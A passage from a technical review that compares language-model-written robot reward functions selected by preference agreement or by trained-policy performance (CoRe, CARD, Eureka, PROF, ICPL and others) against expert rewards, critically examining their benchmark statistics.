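| Peg Insert | 50.0 | 65.3 | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| *Meta-World average* | 53.2 | 72.8 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Fold Cloth | −0.68 | −0.49 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
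| Straighten Rope | 15.8 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Pass Water | −88.1 | −60.7 | −35.8 | −38.8 |

No score fell from one reported round to the next, which is encouraging for a method that never trains a policy to compare its candidates. But GPT-4.1 mini also rewrites the reward in every round in response to the training results, and this could account for most of the improvement. Ni and colleagues do not report an experiment that keeps the rewriting but picks among the four candidates at random, which would separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection. They also do not say whether each column comes from new policies trained on that round's reward or from runs in which the search stopped at that round.

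The comparison with Eureka comes closer to testing the selection rule. The code selected by preference agreement did better on six tasks, equally well on two, and worse on Button Press and Fold Cloth. This result is respectable, because Eureka had the simulator's source code and CoRe did not, but it is also fragile. Eureka's scores of 66.7, 66.7 and 33.3 on Button Press, Peg Insert and Hammer are consistent with three runs per task that each succeeded or failed completely. One failed run would then lower a task's score by 33 points and the seven-task average by almost 5. The 7.9-point gap between the averages is therefore equivalent to fewer than two failed runs out of 21.

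The residual's performance depends on the VLM's estimates of progress in each frame as well as on preferences. Without those estimates, the residual alone fell from 49.3 to 12.7 per cent on Hammer and from 36.0 to 0 on Peg Insert. On Straighten Rope it fell from 19.0 to 17.4, below the expert reward.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether the rewards rise as the task advances in a recording of expert behaviour. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when there is no tendency either way. The average over ten tasks was 0.88 for the combined reward, 0.77 for the residual, and 0.56 for the residual without the frame-by-frame estimates. Ni and colleagues give no figure for the expert reward or for the selected code alone, so the test shows that the two parts work better together but not how they compare with the expert's formula.

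### Straightening a rope

CoRe's largest gain over the expert reward came on Straighten Rope. In this task, two grippers hold the ends of a simulated rope that starts in a random shape, and the policy moves both ends in small steps to pull it straight. CoRe scored 20.6, 14 per cent higher than the expert reward's 18.1. Ni and colleagues also report that CoRe learned fastest on this task and gave the most stable results.

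The meaning of this win depends on what the score measures, and they describe the score only as the "episode return". That term usually means the sum of the environment's rewards over an episode, which here would be the sum of the expert reward itself. But they took their SoftGym tasks from *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), whose released code customises the rope and cloth tasks, so the standard SoftGym definition may not apply.

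If "return" has its ordinary meaning, the policy trained on the expert reward scored lower than CoRe's policy on the reward it was trained to maximise. The expert reward would then describe the task well enough, at least to distinguish these two policies, but would be a poor training signal over 100,000 steps. CoRe's gain would come from better optimisation, which means getting closer to the best policy under a given objective, and not from a better specification of the objective. If the return measures something else, such as the rope's length, the expert reward might also have specified the wrong objective. The optimisation reading seems more likely, but Ni and colleagues report nothing that settles it.

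The expert reward was easy to beat on the rope task. Ni and colleagues report scores for 13 other methods and partial versions of CoRe. Five beat the expert reward, one tied with it and seven did worse. One of the five was the sparse reward, which scored 18.6 even though it gave the robot no guidance until the rope was straight.

The most surprising of the five is PrefVLM, which Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Preference VLM*. It starts with preference labels from a VLM and asks people to label the pairs on which the VLM is uncertain. Its code was not public, so Ni and colleagues had to rebuild it. Their version averaged 18.6 per cent on Meta-World, with 1.3 on Hammer and 0 on Peg Insert. Although it fails on almost every other task, it beat the expert on the rope with a score of 20.5, a tenth of a point behind CoRe.

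PrefVLM had advantages on the rope task. It used 4,100 labels, compared with CoRe's 200, and its robot explored before it began learning the task. Three other methods also explored first and scored between 15.0 and 18.1, so exploration alone does not explain the result. The rope task may depend less on labels than other tasks do. When Wang and colleagues reused a smaller set of labels from earlier runs, their method did about as well on the rope as it had with fresh labels, but worse on Sweep Into.

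Selection by preference agreement accounts for at most a small part of CoRe's margin. The selected code alone scored 18.6, half a point above the expert reward and level with the sparse one. The residual alone scored 19.0, and only the combination scored above 20. The selection also relied on few labels. On this task, CoRe labels ten pairs every 5,000 steps and replaces the formal reward every 25,000, so it based the first replacement on about 50 labels.

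### Cloth and water

The expert reward beat CoRe on the other two SoftGym tasks. On Fold Cloth, the sparse reward did best at −0.04, followed by the expert reward at −0.08 and CoRe at −0.10. Each action on this task is a complete movement that places the cloth's corner at a chosen spot. A robot can find a good fold by chance, so dense guidance helps less than it does when success takes hundreds of small movements. CoRe's selection was also weakest on this task. It replaces the formal reward every 2,500 steps, when it has collected only about 20 labels, so one label can change a candidate's score by as much as five percentage points.

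CoRe's largest loss was on Pass Water, where it scored −30.0 against the expert reward's −18.3. The robot slides a glass of water along a line to a target, and Ni and colleagues told the language model to get as close as possible "without causing too many water droplets to spill". That instruction doesn't specify how to weigh spilled water against progress toward the target. If the return is the sum of the expert reward, the expert's formula has exactly the weighting used in the scoring, while any other reward may weight the two differently. A policy that spilled a little less and arrived a little later might suit a person equally well and still score worse.

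This way of scoring favours the expert reward on both tasks, so it would make the win on the rope task more impressive and the loss on the water task less damning. It also adds up the score at every step, so a robot scores higher if it straightens the rope sooner, even if the rope ends up no straighter.

### Trials on a real robot arm

Ni and colleagues also tested policies on physical UR5 industrial robot arms, with twenty attempts per method on each of five tasks. They rebuilt the simulations to match the real equipment, trained new policies in them, and ran those policies on the arms without further training. CoRe's policies opened the drawer in 90 per cent of attempts, turned the dial in 70 per cent and drove in the nail in 80 per cent. The best results from any other automatic method were 80, 45 and 35 per cent respectively. CoRe also folded the cloth to within 3.2 cm, compared with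 4.5 cm for the next best.

These trials show that CoRe's policies transfer to real hardware better than those of six other automatic methods, but the trials did not include a policy trained on the expert reward. Meta-World already supplies dense rewards for drawers, dials and hammers, so a policy trained on one of these rewards in the rebuilt simulation would have been a natural addition.

The rope trials measured the rope's length at the end of an attempt as a share of its full length, which is a clearer measure than return. CoRe reached 90 per cent in the rebuilt simulation and 84 on the real arms. PrefVLM had scored well above the method of Wang and colleagues by return, 20.5 against 17.9, but it ended with a slightly shorter rope, at 81 per cent against 83 in simulation and 71 against 73 on the arms. The change of measure may not fully explain this reversal, because the trials also used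 new policies and a different simulation. Still, a higher return on this task may not mean a straighter rope.

### CARD's twelve tasks

CARD was tested on six Meta-World tasks and six ManiSkill2 tasks, with five training runs each. GPT-4 wrote a first reward and revised it twice. Sun, Liu and colleagues kept the training settings of Xie and colleagues, which favour the expert reward. They report that CARD's reward matched or beat the expert reward on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat it on 3 of those. In their discussion they are more generous to CARD and describe the other nine tasks as comparable.

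That discussion does not list the three winning tasks and singles out only Sweep Into, where CARD "demonstrates significant improvement compared to the baselines". The baselines include the expert reward, so Sweep Into is probably one of the three, although the remark could refer to the other automatic methods. If it does include the expert, the result contrasts sharply with CoRe, because the expert reward reached 98 per cent on Sweep Into in the tests by Ni and colleagues. How easily an expert reward can be beaten would then depend heavily on the starting positions, the algorithm settings and the length of training.

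It is also unclear whether CARD's three wins are in learning speed or final success. Sun, Liu and colleagues compare the rewards using learning curves, which plot success against training steps, and one curve can surpass another by rising earlier or by ending higher. Their main comparison follows chair pushing for 2 million steps and cabinet doors for 1 million, but their study of further revisions follows both tasks for 8 million. A lead at the earlier cut-off could disappear with longer training.

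CARD came close to the expert reward with three language model queries per task and about 14,000 tokens. Eureka made 96 queries and used about 663,000 tokens. CARD did worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4 on all three tasks where Sun, Liu and colleagues tried both, and much worse on Door Unlock and Drawer Open.

They tested CARD's three kinds of feedback on the same three tasks, the third being Handle Press Side. CARD gives the language model a record of training, samples from the best and worst trajectories, and a report on misordered successes and failures. It performed best with all three, and removing any one could cause a significant drop. Preference feedback therefore helped, but so did feedback that requires a full training run, and the experiment does not show what preference feedback would achieve by itself.

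On most tasks, two revisions of the reward gave results as good as one or three. A third revision significantly improved results on Door Unlock and Sweep Into but made them considerably worse on Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet. Sun, Liu and colleagues suspect that once a reward is well shaped, the language model spoils it with unneeded changes. Their check cannot prevent this because it never compares a reward with the previous version.

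### Unlocking a door

Door Unlock shows what each kind of feedback contributes. GPT-4's first reward function rewarded the robot for moving its hand to the lock and closing the gripper there, and penalised large actions. It gave no reward for turning the lock. The draft had orientation and rotation terms, but GPT-4 had left both at zero, with comments that it lacked the information to fill them in.

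In response to a trained policy's failure, GPT-4 deleted the orientation term, halved the penalty for distance, cut the penalty for large actions to a tenth and doubled the reward for gripping. It also added a rotation term based on one of the numbers describing the lock's orientation, and gave it the largest weight, 2.0. This was the most important correction because it rewarded what the task required, though a comment in the code still called the term a placeholder. Preference agreement played no part in these changes, because CARD has no recorded successes and failures to compare until the first policy has trained.

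In a later revision, GPT-4 added a success bonus in response to preference feedback. The change is sensible, and Meta-World's expert reward for sweeping has a similar bonus.

A success bonus is also the easiest way to pass CARD's check. In the earlier sweeping example, the robot that stopped 6 cm short averaged −0.08 per step, and the one that idled and then succeeded averaged −0.22. The cube was in the hole for the second half of the successful episode, so a bonus of 0.3 for each of those steps would raise that robot's average to about −0.07 and put the pair in the right order. But a robot that had never succeeded would get the same guidance as before, because the bonus applies only once the cube is in the hole. On Door Unlock, the bonus arrived after the reward had gained a rotation term, when the robot had a better chance of receiving it.

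### How much the runs can show

With three runs per reward, even a clean sweep, in which all three policies trained with one reward beat all three trained with the other, is weak evidence. If two rewards are equally good, the chance of a clean sweep for a particular one is 1 in 20. Ni and colleagues compared CoRe with the expert on five tasks where the expert's success rate was below 100 per cent or the score had no upper limit. Across those five comparisons, the chance of at least one clean sweep for CoRe by luck alone is about 23 per cent. Ni and colleagues tabulate only averages and show the spread between runs as shaded bands around the learning curves, so the rope result may not be a clean sweep.

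The perfect scores are also uncertain. Even if training with a reward failed completely one time in five, three runs would all succeed about half the time. CoRe's 100 per cent on Peg Insert is therefore good evidence that it can solve the task, but not that it does so reliably.

For Hammer, more test episodes alone would hardly help. Even if every training run produced an equally good policy, researchers would need roughly 8,000 episodes per reward, rather than the 150 CoRe apparently used, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 97.3 and 98.0 per cent.

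CARD's five runs per reward provide considerably stronger evidence. If the two rewards were equally good, all five CARD runs would outscore all five expert-reward runs by chance in only one of 252 comparisons. The discussion of the results gives no final scores or significance tests for CARD's three wins, so it doesn't show whether any of them was this decisive.

The two sets of runs also reflect different sources of chance variation. CoRe searches for its formal reward during training, so its three runs reflect some of the variation in what GPT-4.1 mini writes. CARD finishes its reward first, and Sun, Liu and colleagues appear to have run the search once per task and then trained five policies on the result. Those five policies show how good that one reward is, but measuring how often CARD finds a reward that beats the expert's would take several independent searches on the same task.

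## Other ways of turning preferences into a reward

CoRe and CARD use preference labels to accept or reject finished reward code. Other methods use preferences to adjust the numbers inside a formula, to train a neural network that serves as the reward, or to choose between trained robots. Tuned formulas and neural networks have both beaten a benchmark's own reward, so beating it does not require selecting code by preference agreement. But few of these experiments both involve manipulation and train a policy on the expert reward. In the clearest win among those few, about half of the margin came from the formula a language model wrote before any tuning.

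### Tuning the numbers in a formula

When a language model writes a reward, it often picks sensible terms but guesses how much each should count. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) addresses this problem. GPT-4 breaks the task into steps, lists what the robot should and should not do in each, and writes a reward whose weights and thresholds are all adjustable. The method then uses preferences to adjust these weights and thresholds while keeping the terms fixed.

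On ManiSkill2 this happens every 10,000 training steps. The method collects five new episodes from the current policy and five older ones from the replay buffer, spread across the range of rewards. GPT-4 ranks the ten after reading a text description of how each one ended, for example whether the robot had grasped the peg and how far the peg was from the hole. The reward function also ranks them. Ten episodes make 45 pairs, and the method keeps every pair on which the two rankings disagree. It also keeps an equal number on which they agree, so that correcting one mistake is less likely to create another.

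The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then searches randomly for numbers that make GPT-4's preferences more probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which CoRe also uses to fit its residual reward. The method adopts the new numbers only if they reduce the disagreement. If several sets reduce it equally, the method uses the one closest to the current values.

The cabinet tasks show how this can repair a badly weighted reward. When a reward gave a lot for reaching the handle and little for pulling, the robot learned to just keep its hand on the handle, because clumsy pulling broke contact and lost reward. GPT-4 preferred episodes in which the robot had pulled further, so the search raised the weight on pulling. CoRe could make the same repair only if one of its four candidates happened to have a better weight.

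The robot sometimes fails even when GPT-4 and the reward rank every pair the same way. If the success rate is then below 50 per cent, GPT-4 picks a reward parameter to raise or lower, and the method searches in that direction for values that preserve the ranking. Zeng and colleagues treat full agreement as insufficient, at least on a sample of ten episodes, and use the measured success rate to detect the problem.

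In tests on six tasks, with five training runs each, the tuned reward came close to ManiSkill2's expert reward on five. On the sixth, pushing a chair, it reached a success rate of 83.65 per cent, while the expert reward peaked at 35.34 per cent. This margin is far larger than any of CoRe's on Meta-World.

Preferences account for only part of the gain, however. GPT-4's original formula reached 60.59 per cent before its numbers were tuned, which accounts for 25 of the 48 points. In a separate breakdown of the chair task, the untuned formula scored 69 per cent, tuning by rankings alone gave 74, GPT-4's direct suggestions alone gave 76, and both together gave 84. The standard deviations were between 10 and 16 points, so the five-point gain from rankings alone could easily be chance. Tuning had a clearer effect on picking up the cube and inserting the peg, where the untuned formulas almost never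 worked and the tuned ones did nearly as well as the expert's.

The reward in the chair result also kept changing during training. In picking up a cube, for example, the method first stressed approaching the object, then grasping it, then carrying it to the goal. Zeng and colleagues warn that a new policy trained only on the final numbers may not do as well. The win over the expert's fixed formula on the chair may therefore have come from a sequence of formulas, each suited to what the robot could do at the time. CoRe also replaces its formula during training, so the same caution applies to its wins.

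On three further tasks, the method scored 100 per cent against Eureka's 0 for pushing a door open and 94.5 against 0.2 for opening scissors, while both reached 100 per cent on a cabinet. But Eureka judged each candidate reward after only five rounds of policy updates, and Zeng and colleagues observed that visible progress often took hundreds or thousands. The comparison mainly shows the danger of judging rewards by very short trials, and it did not include an expert-designed reward.

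Li, Hao and colleagues also tune the numbers in a reward function on preference labels. Their method recombines parts of different reward functions as well, according to Sun, Lyu and colleagues. Any advantage over an expert reward would therefore reflect both the search over code and the tuning.

### Fitting a neural network to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as rewards, years before language models wrote reward code. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Typically, three networks learn from different random samples of these labels, and the robot trains on their average output. The system mostly selects pairs on which the networks disagree. Labelling continues during training, so new clips show the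 robot's current behaviour.

The networks start with no information about the task, so they have to infer from which clips people prefer that the cube belongs in the hole. A language model can get this from text.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to come close to the results of training on the benchmarks' own rewards. On eight simulated robotics tasks, mostly balancing and moving about, they nearly achieved this with 700 human labels. With 1,400 artificial labels, which a computer produced by comparing totals of the original reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the original. They suggest that it may have been better shaped, since it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

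They measured success by the original reward, so these wins must mean that the network was easier to learn from, not that it described the goal better. That is also the more likely explanation for CoRe's win on the rope.

In two cases, people seem to have added guidance. Labellers for a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked much better than artificial ones. The original reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game *Enduro*, people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, and the resulting policy beat one that a similar algorithm had learned from the game's score. DQN did about as well as the human-trained policy by using the score directly, so the advantage depended on the learning algorithm. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

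Christiano and colleagues tried giving the network more information by training it to predict each clip's total under the original reward, instead of which clip had the higher total. This worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size, whereas a comparison discards the size of the difference.

Collecting labels only at the start of training worked badly. In *Pong*, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. CoRe, whose labels run out early in training, may be partly exposed to the same problem.

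None of these tasks required a robot to handle an object. The most direct evidence for manipulation comes from the rope task of Ni and colleagues. On that task, the neural reward of Wang and colleagues did slightly worse than the expert's reward. PrefVLM's neural reward, which doesn't require selecting reward code, beat the expert's by nearly as much as CoRe did. But PrefVLM failed on almost every other task, so a neural reward that beats the expert's on one manipulation task may be useless on another.

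### Choosing between trained robots

Another way to choose a reward is to train a robot on each candidate and ask a person which robot behaves best, instead of checking whether each candidate ranks recordings correctly. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this in five rounds.

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions that run.
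2. The learning algorithm PPO trains a policy on each.
3. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives the code behind both, the values that each part of the reward took during training, and an account of how the winning rewards have changed between rounds. It then writes six new ones.

The person needs five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four more to find the worst of the rest. That makes 45 comparisons over five rounds, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. Few labels are enough because each one reflects a full training run. A reward that ranks recordings well but trains a poor policy has no advantage, because the person sees only the trained policy's behavior. Each search requires training 30 policies, with a wait of several hours between rounds of questions.

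The main experiments used a simulated judge that always chose the policies with the highest and lowest task scores. Three of the nine tasks involve manipulation. In one, a robot arm opens a cabinet. In the other two, the Shadow and Allegro robot hands turn an object to a target orientation, and the score counts consecutive successes. The language model without feedback also wrote 30 rewards per search.

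| Source of the reward | Cabinet | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three neural methods, 15,000 labels | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Language model without feedback | 1.00 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| ICPL, simulated judge | 1.00 | 13.23 | 25.03 |
| ICPL, human judges | not tested | 10.74 | 24.13 |
| Eureka | 1.00 | 11.53 | 25.25 |

The table has no row for a policy trained on the expert's dense reward, so it doesn't show whether ICPL surpassed such a policy. Yu, Tan and colleagues used the dense rewards to label pairs for the neural methods, and training a policy on each reward would have answered the question. ICPL did about as well as Eureka, which received the task scores themselves, but Eureka is also an automatic method.

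The neural methods did very badly on the hand tasks, even with 15,000 labels computed from the expert reward. Part of the reason may be that they compared whole episodes instead of the usual short segments. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of *ICPL* that this was necessary because the episodes varied in length. Still, the language model reached 9.48 and 23.88 without any feedback, so on these tasks, reading the task description and the simulator's code helped far more than thousands of preferences.

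The scores are also highly selective, since each is the peak score of the best policy from five separate searches, or 150 training runs in all. ICPL's best score on the cabinet was perfect, but the standard deviation between searches was 0.24. On the Allegro Hand, its lead of 1.15 over no feedback is small compared with the standard deviations of 3.7 and 7.9. The 40 per cent gain on the Shadow Hand is better evidence that choosing between behaviours helped.

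With real people as judges, the gains over no feedback shrank to 13 per cent on the Shadow Hand and 1 per cent on the Allegro Hand. The average gain across five tasks was about 18 per cent, but more than half came from a quadcopter learning to hover. Even the small gains on the hands may not come from the volunteers' choices, because the human trials used GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback are the same figures as in the earlier experiments, which used an older GPT-4 model.

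People contributed something more distinctive when the task was to make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human". In the first round, a volunteer preferred a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground to one that cleared the ground by raising one leg and pushing off with the other. By the later rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to one produced without feedback. CARD's success flags would have ranked the first two robots in the opposite order. The task was not manipulation and had no expert reward to beat, but many manipulation tasks also produce promising failed attempts that a success check would discard.

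### Ranking reward code for recorded data

PROF is the closest of these methods to CoRe because it also selects reward code by agreement. But its robot learns only from fixed recordings, using IQL, an algorithm that avoids relying on actions not in the recordings.

Sun, Lyu and colleagues compared PROF with the same algorithm trained on the benchmark's own rewards. PROF's total score was higher on nine sets of walking and running data, 724.8 against 692.4, and on six sets of maze data, 409.4 against 378.0. The maze reward was sparse, so the maze result does not show that PROF outperformed a dense expert reward.

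The only manipulation results come from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. The last column shows results for SEABO, an earlier method that rewards each step based on how close it is to the nearest step in one demonstration.

| Task and recordings | Benchmark's reward | PROF | SEABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 70.7 | 85.8 | 94.3 |
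| Pen, cloned | 37.2 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| Door, human | 3.3 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Door, cloned | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Relocate, human | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Relocate, cloned | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hammer, human | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Hammer, cloned | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| *Total* | 116.4 | 150.1 | 153.6 |

Sun, Lyu and colleagues report an average improvement of 102.3 per cent over the benchmark's reward. That figure is misleading. On the "relocate" task, which involves moving an object to a target, the score with human recordings rose from 0.1 to 0.5. This counts as a gain of 400 per cent, although both robots were close to useless. The total score rose by 29 per cent, and nearly three quarters of that rise came from the two pen rows, where the runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 points for PROF.

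Even the pen results do not isolate the effect of a better formula. Sun, Lyu and colleagues took the scores for the benchmark's reward from the SEABO paper and scaled PROF's rewards differently. For the human pen recordings, which gave the largest gain, they also changed their usual scaling to improve performance. The totals in the table use two rounds of revision, the best of the four settings they tried. With zero, one or three rounds, PROF scored between 124 and 131, a lead of 8 to 14 points instead of 34.

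SEABO beat the benchmark's reward by slightly more in total than PROF did, without using a language model, reward code or preference ranking. Selecting a reward by preference agreement was therefore not necessary to beat the benchmark's reward on these recordings.

PROF's code for the door task produced a very poor policy, which scored 8.1 out of 100, even though the code looks like an improvement on the benchmark's reward. The benchmark's reward penalises distance from the handle, a closed door and fast movement, and adds bonuses as the hinge opens. PROF's version also rewards opening the latch and discourages large actions.

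Any result from recorded data is also hard to interpret, because the robot can do well with a bad reward. An offline algorithm keeps the policy near the recorded actions, since it cannot test others. If skilled controllers made the recordings, staying close to them already produces skilled behaviour. With a reward that gave every step the same value, the algorithm would roughly copy its data, and the resulting policy might still score highly.

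In the walking data, the choice of reward mattered much more on some sets of recordings than on others. Sun, Lyu and colleagues include plain imitation, which uses no reward, and UDS, which gives the lowest reward to everything except the expert's own recording. On one set for a two-legged walker, which includes expert data, imitation and UDS both scored 107.5, the benchmark's reward 109.6 and PROF 109.8, so almost any reward would have worked about as well. On recordings from a walker that was still learning, imitation scored 26.0, UDS 17.7, the benchmark's reward 73.8 and PROF 82.4. PROF's lead is more informative there because the reward made a large difference. Over all nine sets, UDS's total score was about 70 per cent of the total for the benchmark's reward.

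The comparison on Adroit, PROF's only manipulation tasks, includes neither imitation nor UDS, so the results don't show how much of PROF's pen score came from its reward and how much from the recordings. This doubt applies less to CoRe's and CARD's results, because their robots start without recordings and have to discover the behaviour under the reward being tested.

### Preferences on a physical robot

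In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with a physical Franka arm and two cameras. They argue that a single overall preference is often ambiguous. For example, a robot plating toast may use its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Annotators therefore compare two recordings on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating. On some tasks, the annotators name the criteria themselves.

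A vision-language model learns from these labels to score a recording on any named criterion. The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores written into its instructions. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot instead searches for actions that raise the reward.

The table gives success rates in per cent, from 20 attempts per method on each task.

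| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the original recordings | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitation with successful attempts added | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall preferences, extra labels | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Preferences on several criteria | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The cube task favours the new method, because the robot had to put the cube in a particular bowl and only the separate criteria specified which one. Without that task, using several criteria still averages 73 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for imitation with successful attempts added. Overall preferences did no better than success labels, even when annotators supplied many more preferences. CoRe's F_p relies on the same kind of overall label, though CoRe's VLM only has to judge which clip ends closer to the finished task.

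The way the policy uses the reward may matter as much as the reward itself. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in order, Torne and colleagues used the average score across several criteria to decide how strongly the policy should imitate each recording. The policy succeeded 18 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 84 per cent when the separate scores were included in its input instead, and 79 per cent when a single overall score was included. Most of the improvement on that task came from including scores in the input, with little sign that the extra criteria helped.

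The experiments did not include an expert's hand-written dense reward, so they cannot show whether human preferences would beat one on a real arm. Such a reward would be hard to supply because this robot has only camera images and no simulator to report exact positions. Torne and colleagues mention two other reward models from 2026, RoboReward and Robometer, as attempts to give robots graded rewards, but criticise them for measuring progress on the task but not how the robot carries it out. Under such a measure, a robot could score well by putting every plate in the right place, even if it dropped each one from a height.

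## Rewards selected by the behaviour they produce

A more direct way to choose among candidate rewards is to train a policy on each one and keep the reward whose policy does best. This needs no preference labels, only a success metric or a judge who watches the result, but each candidate requires its own training run. Rewards chosen this way have beaten expert rewards more often than rewards chosen by preference agreement have, and usually by wider margins. However, they did so mostly on tasks where the expert reward left more room for improvement.

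### From a single draft to a search

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write one dense reward, without a search, from the goal and a compact description of the simulator written as Python classes. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. In a second version, the prompt also contained a proven reward for a similar task. The resulting policies matched or beat the expert reward on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, including the four wins described earlier. When a draft failed, a person could watch a video of the trained robot and describe the problem in plain words. Fewer than three rounds of this feedback could raise the success rate from 0 to almost 100 per cent.

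Eureka, the method of Ma and colleagues, automates the watching and commenting. It gives GPT-4 the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and actions, then repeats four steps.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. PPO trains a policy on each.
3. The success metric scores the policies, and Eureka picks the reward behind the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, along with a record of how each of its parts and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

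A search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five separate searches per task, so it can try 400 rewards before it returns one. When GPT-4 saw only the task scores instead of the record in step 4, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates, with revision between them, produced better rewards than 32 first drafts.

### What the 83 per cent counts

According to its abstract, Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks". The 29 tasks were all simulated. Nine came from the Isaac Gym simulator, and 20 required a pair of robot hands to pass, turn or lift objects. In the detailed results, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the expert on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the abstract's figure counts ties as wins.

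Only three of the Isaac tasks involve manipulation: opening a cabinet, and turning an object with the Allegro or the Shadow robot hand. Eureka therefore matched or beat the expert on 18 of 23 manipulation tasks, or 78 per cent. All five losses were on two-handed tasks.

Ma and colleagues also measured the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the expert's on the Isaac tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly but still trained better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and a few rewards with negative correlations did much better than the expert's.

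The two rewards may describe the same goal despite their weak correlation. In the earlier sweeping example, rewards for closeness and for progress both encourage sweeping but can rank the same clips in opposite orders. Still, the weak correlation is a reason to check where preference labels come from. If a computer produced them from the expert reward, as in some of the experiments described earlier, selection by agreement would favour candidates that resemble the expert's formula and might discard the ones that would surpass it.

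### Later searches on the same tasks

Several groups have since repeated the comparison on the Isaac tasks with newer search methods. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the search as a tree, in which each node holds one reward and the results of training on it. The language model can revise a promising reward, combine it with better ones from other branches, or try a deliberately different one. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts the language model in three separate roles, to propose unusual rewards, stabilise the best reward and recombine good ones. It keeps the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward from the latest round.

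Both groups trained new policies on the expert reward. The hand scores below count consecutive successful turns, and the cabinet score is the share of attempts that succeeded. Each search tried 80 candidates.

| Tested by | Reward | Allegro Hand | Cabinet | Shadow Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Expert | 11.41 | 0.11 | 8.56 |
| | Eureka, GPT-4o mini | 13.87 | 0.01 | 10.81 |
| | RF-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 22.52 | 0.35 | 13.13 |
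| | Eureka, GPT-4o | 22.55 | 0.52 | 12.27 |
| | RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 24.04 | 0.79 | 14.09 |
| Chang and colleagues | Expert | 11.37 | 0.12 | 6.94 |
| | Eureka, Qwen3-Max | 19.24 | 0.38 | 4.93 |
| | RF-Agent, Qwen3-Max | 20.42 | 0.82 | 7.97 |
| | R²E, Qwen3-Max | 23.45 | 1.00 | 8.96 |

Both groups also tested an automated version of *REvolve*. Including those results, a reward found by search had a higher average score than the expert's in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were Eureka rewards. However, the 30 comparisons cover only three tasks, so they are far from independent. The Allegro Hand result is the most convincing, because most of the searches nearly doubled the expert's score or did better. On the Shadow Hand, R²E's lead of two turns is not much larger than the standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3.

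The cabinet needs separate treatment because the expert reward hardly works there. It opened the cabinet in about one attempt in nine. Both groups summarise their results with a normalised score:

(method − sparse) / (expert − sparse)

The sparse reward almost never opens the cabinet and the expert reward rarely does, so the denominator for this task is small. With the rounded scores of Gao and colleagues, RF-Agent gets (0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04), or about 10.7, on the cabinet. This one task accounts for more than half of RF-Agent's average of 2.68 over seven tasks, and for more than half of R²E's average of 2.49 over six. These averages mostly show that a search can find a reward that works on a task where the expert reward fails.

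Results on two-handed tasks support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 512 candidate rewards on ten such tasks and grouped the tasks by how well the expert reward did. Among the tasks where it did well, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half its success rate on three: placing an object in a bucket, removing a bottle cap and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched the expert reward or did slightly better. Where the expert reward did badly, as with kettles and doors, all the searches did well. Chang and colleagues report a higher average success rate than the expert reward's on all eight of their two-handed tasks.

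Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, build each reward from a store of reusable parts and report even higher scores, with 28.89 on the Allegro Hand and 0.997 on the cabinet. But they did not train policies on the expert reward. They took the expert scores for the Isaac tasks from the RF-Agent paper, while their own experiments used a different language model and training schedule. Eureka also scored higher under these conditions, with 17.11 on the Shadow Hand compared with 12.27 in the earlier tests, so part of the apparent lead over the expert may come from these changes. Their 6.6 per cent improvement on ten two-handed tasks is relative to Eureka, not to an expert reward.

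### Judging the policy by watching it

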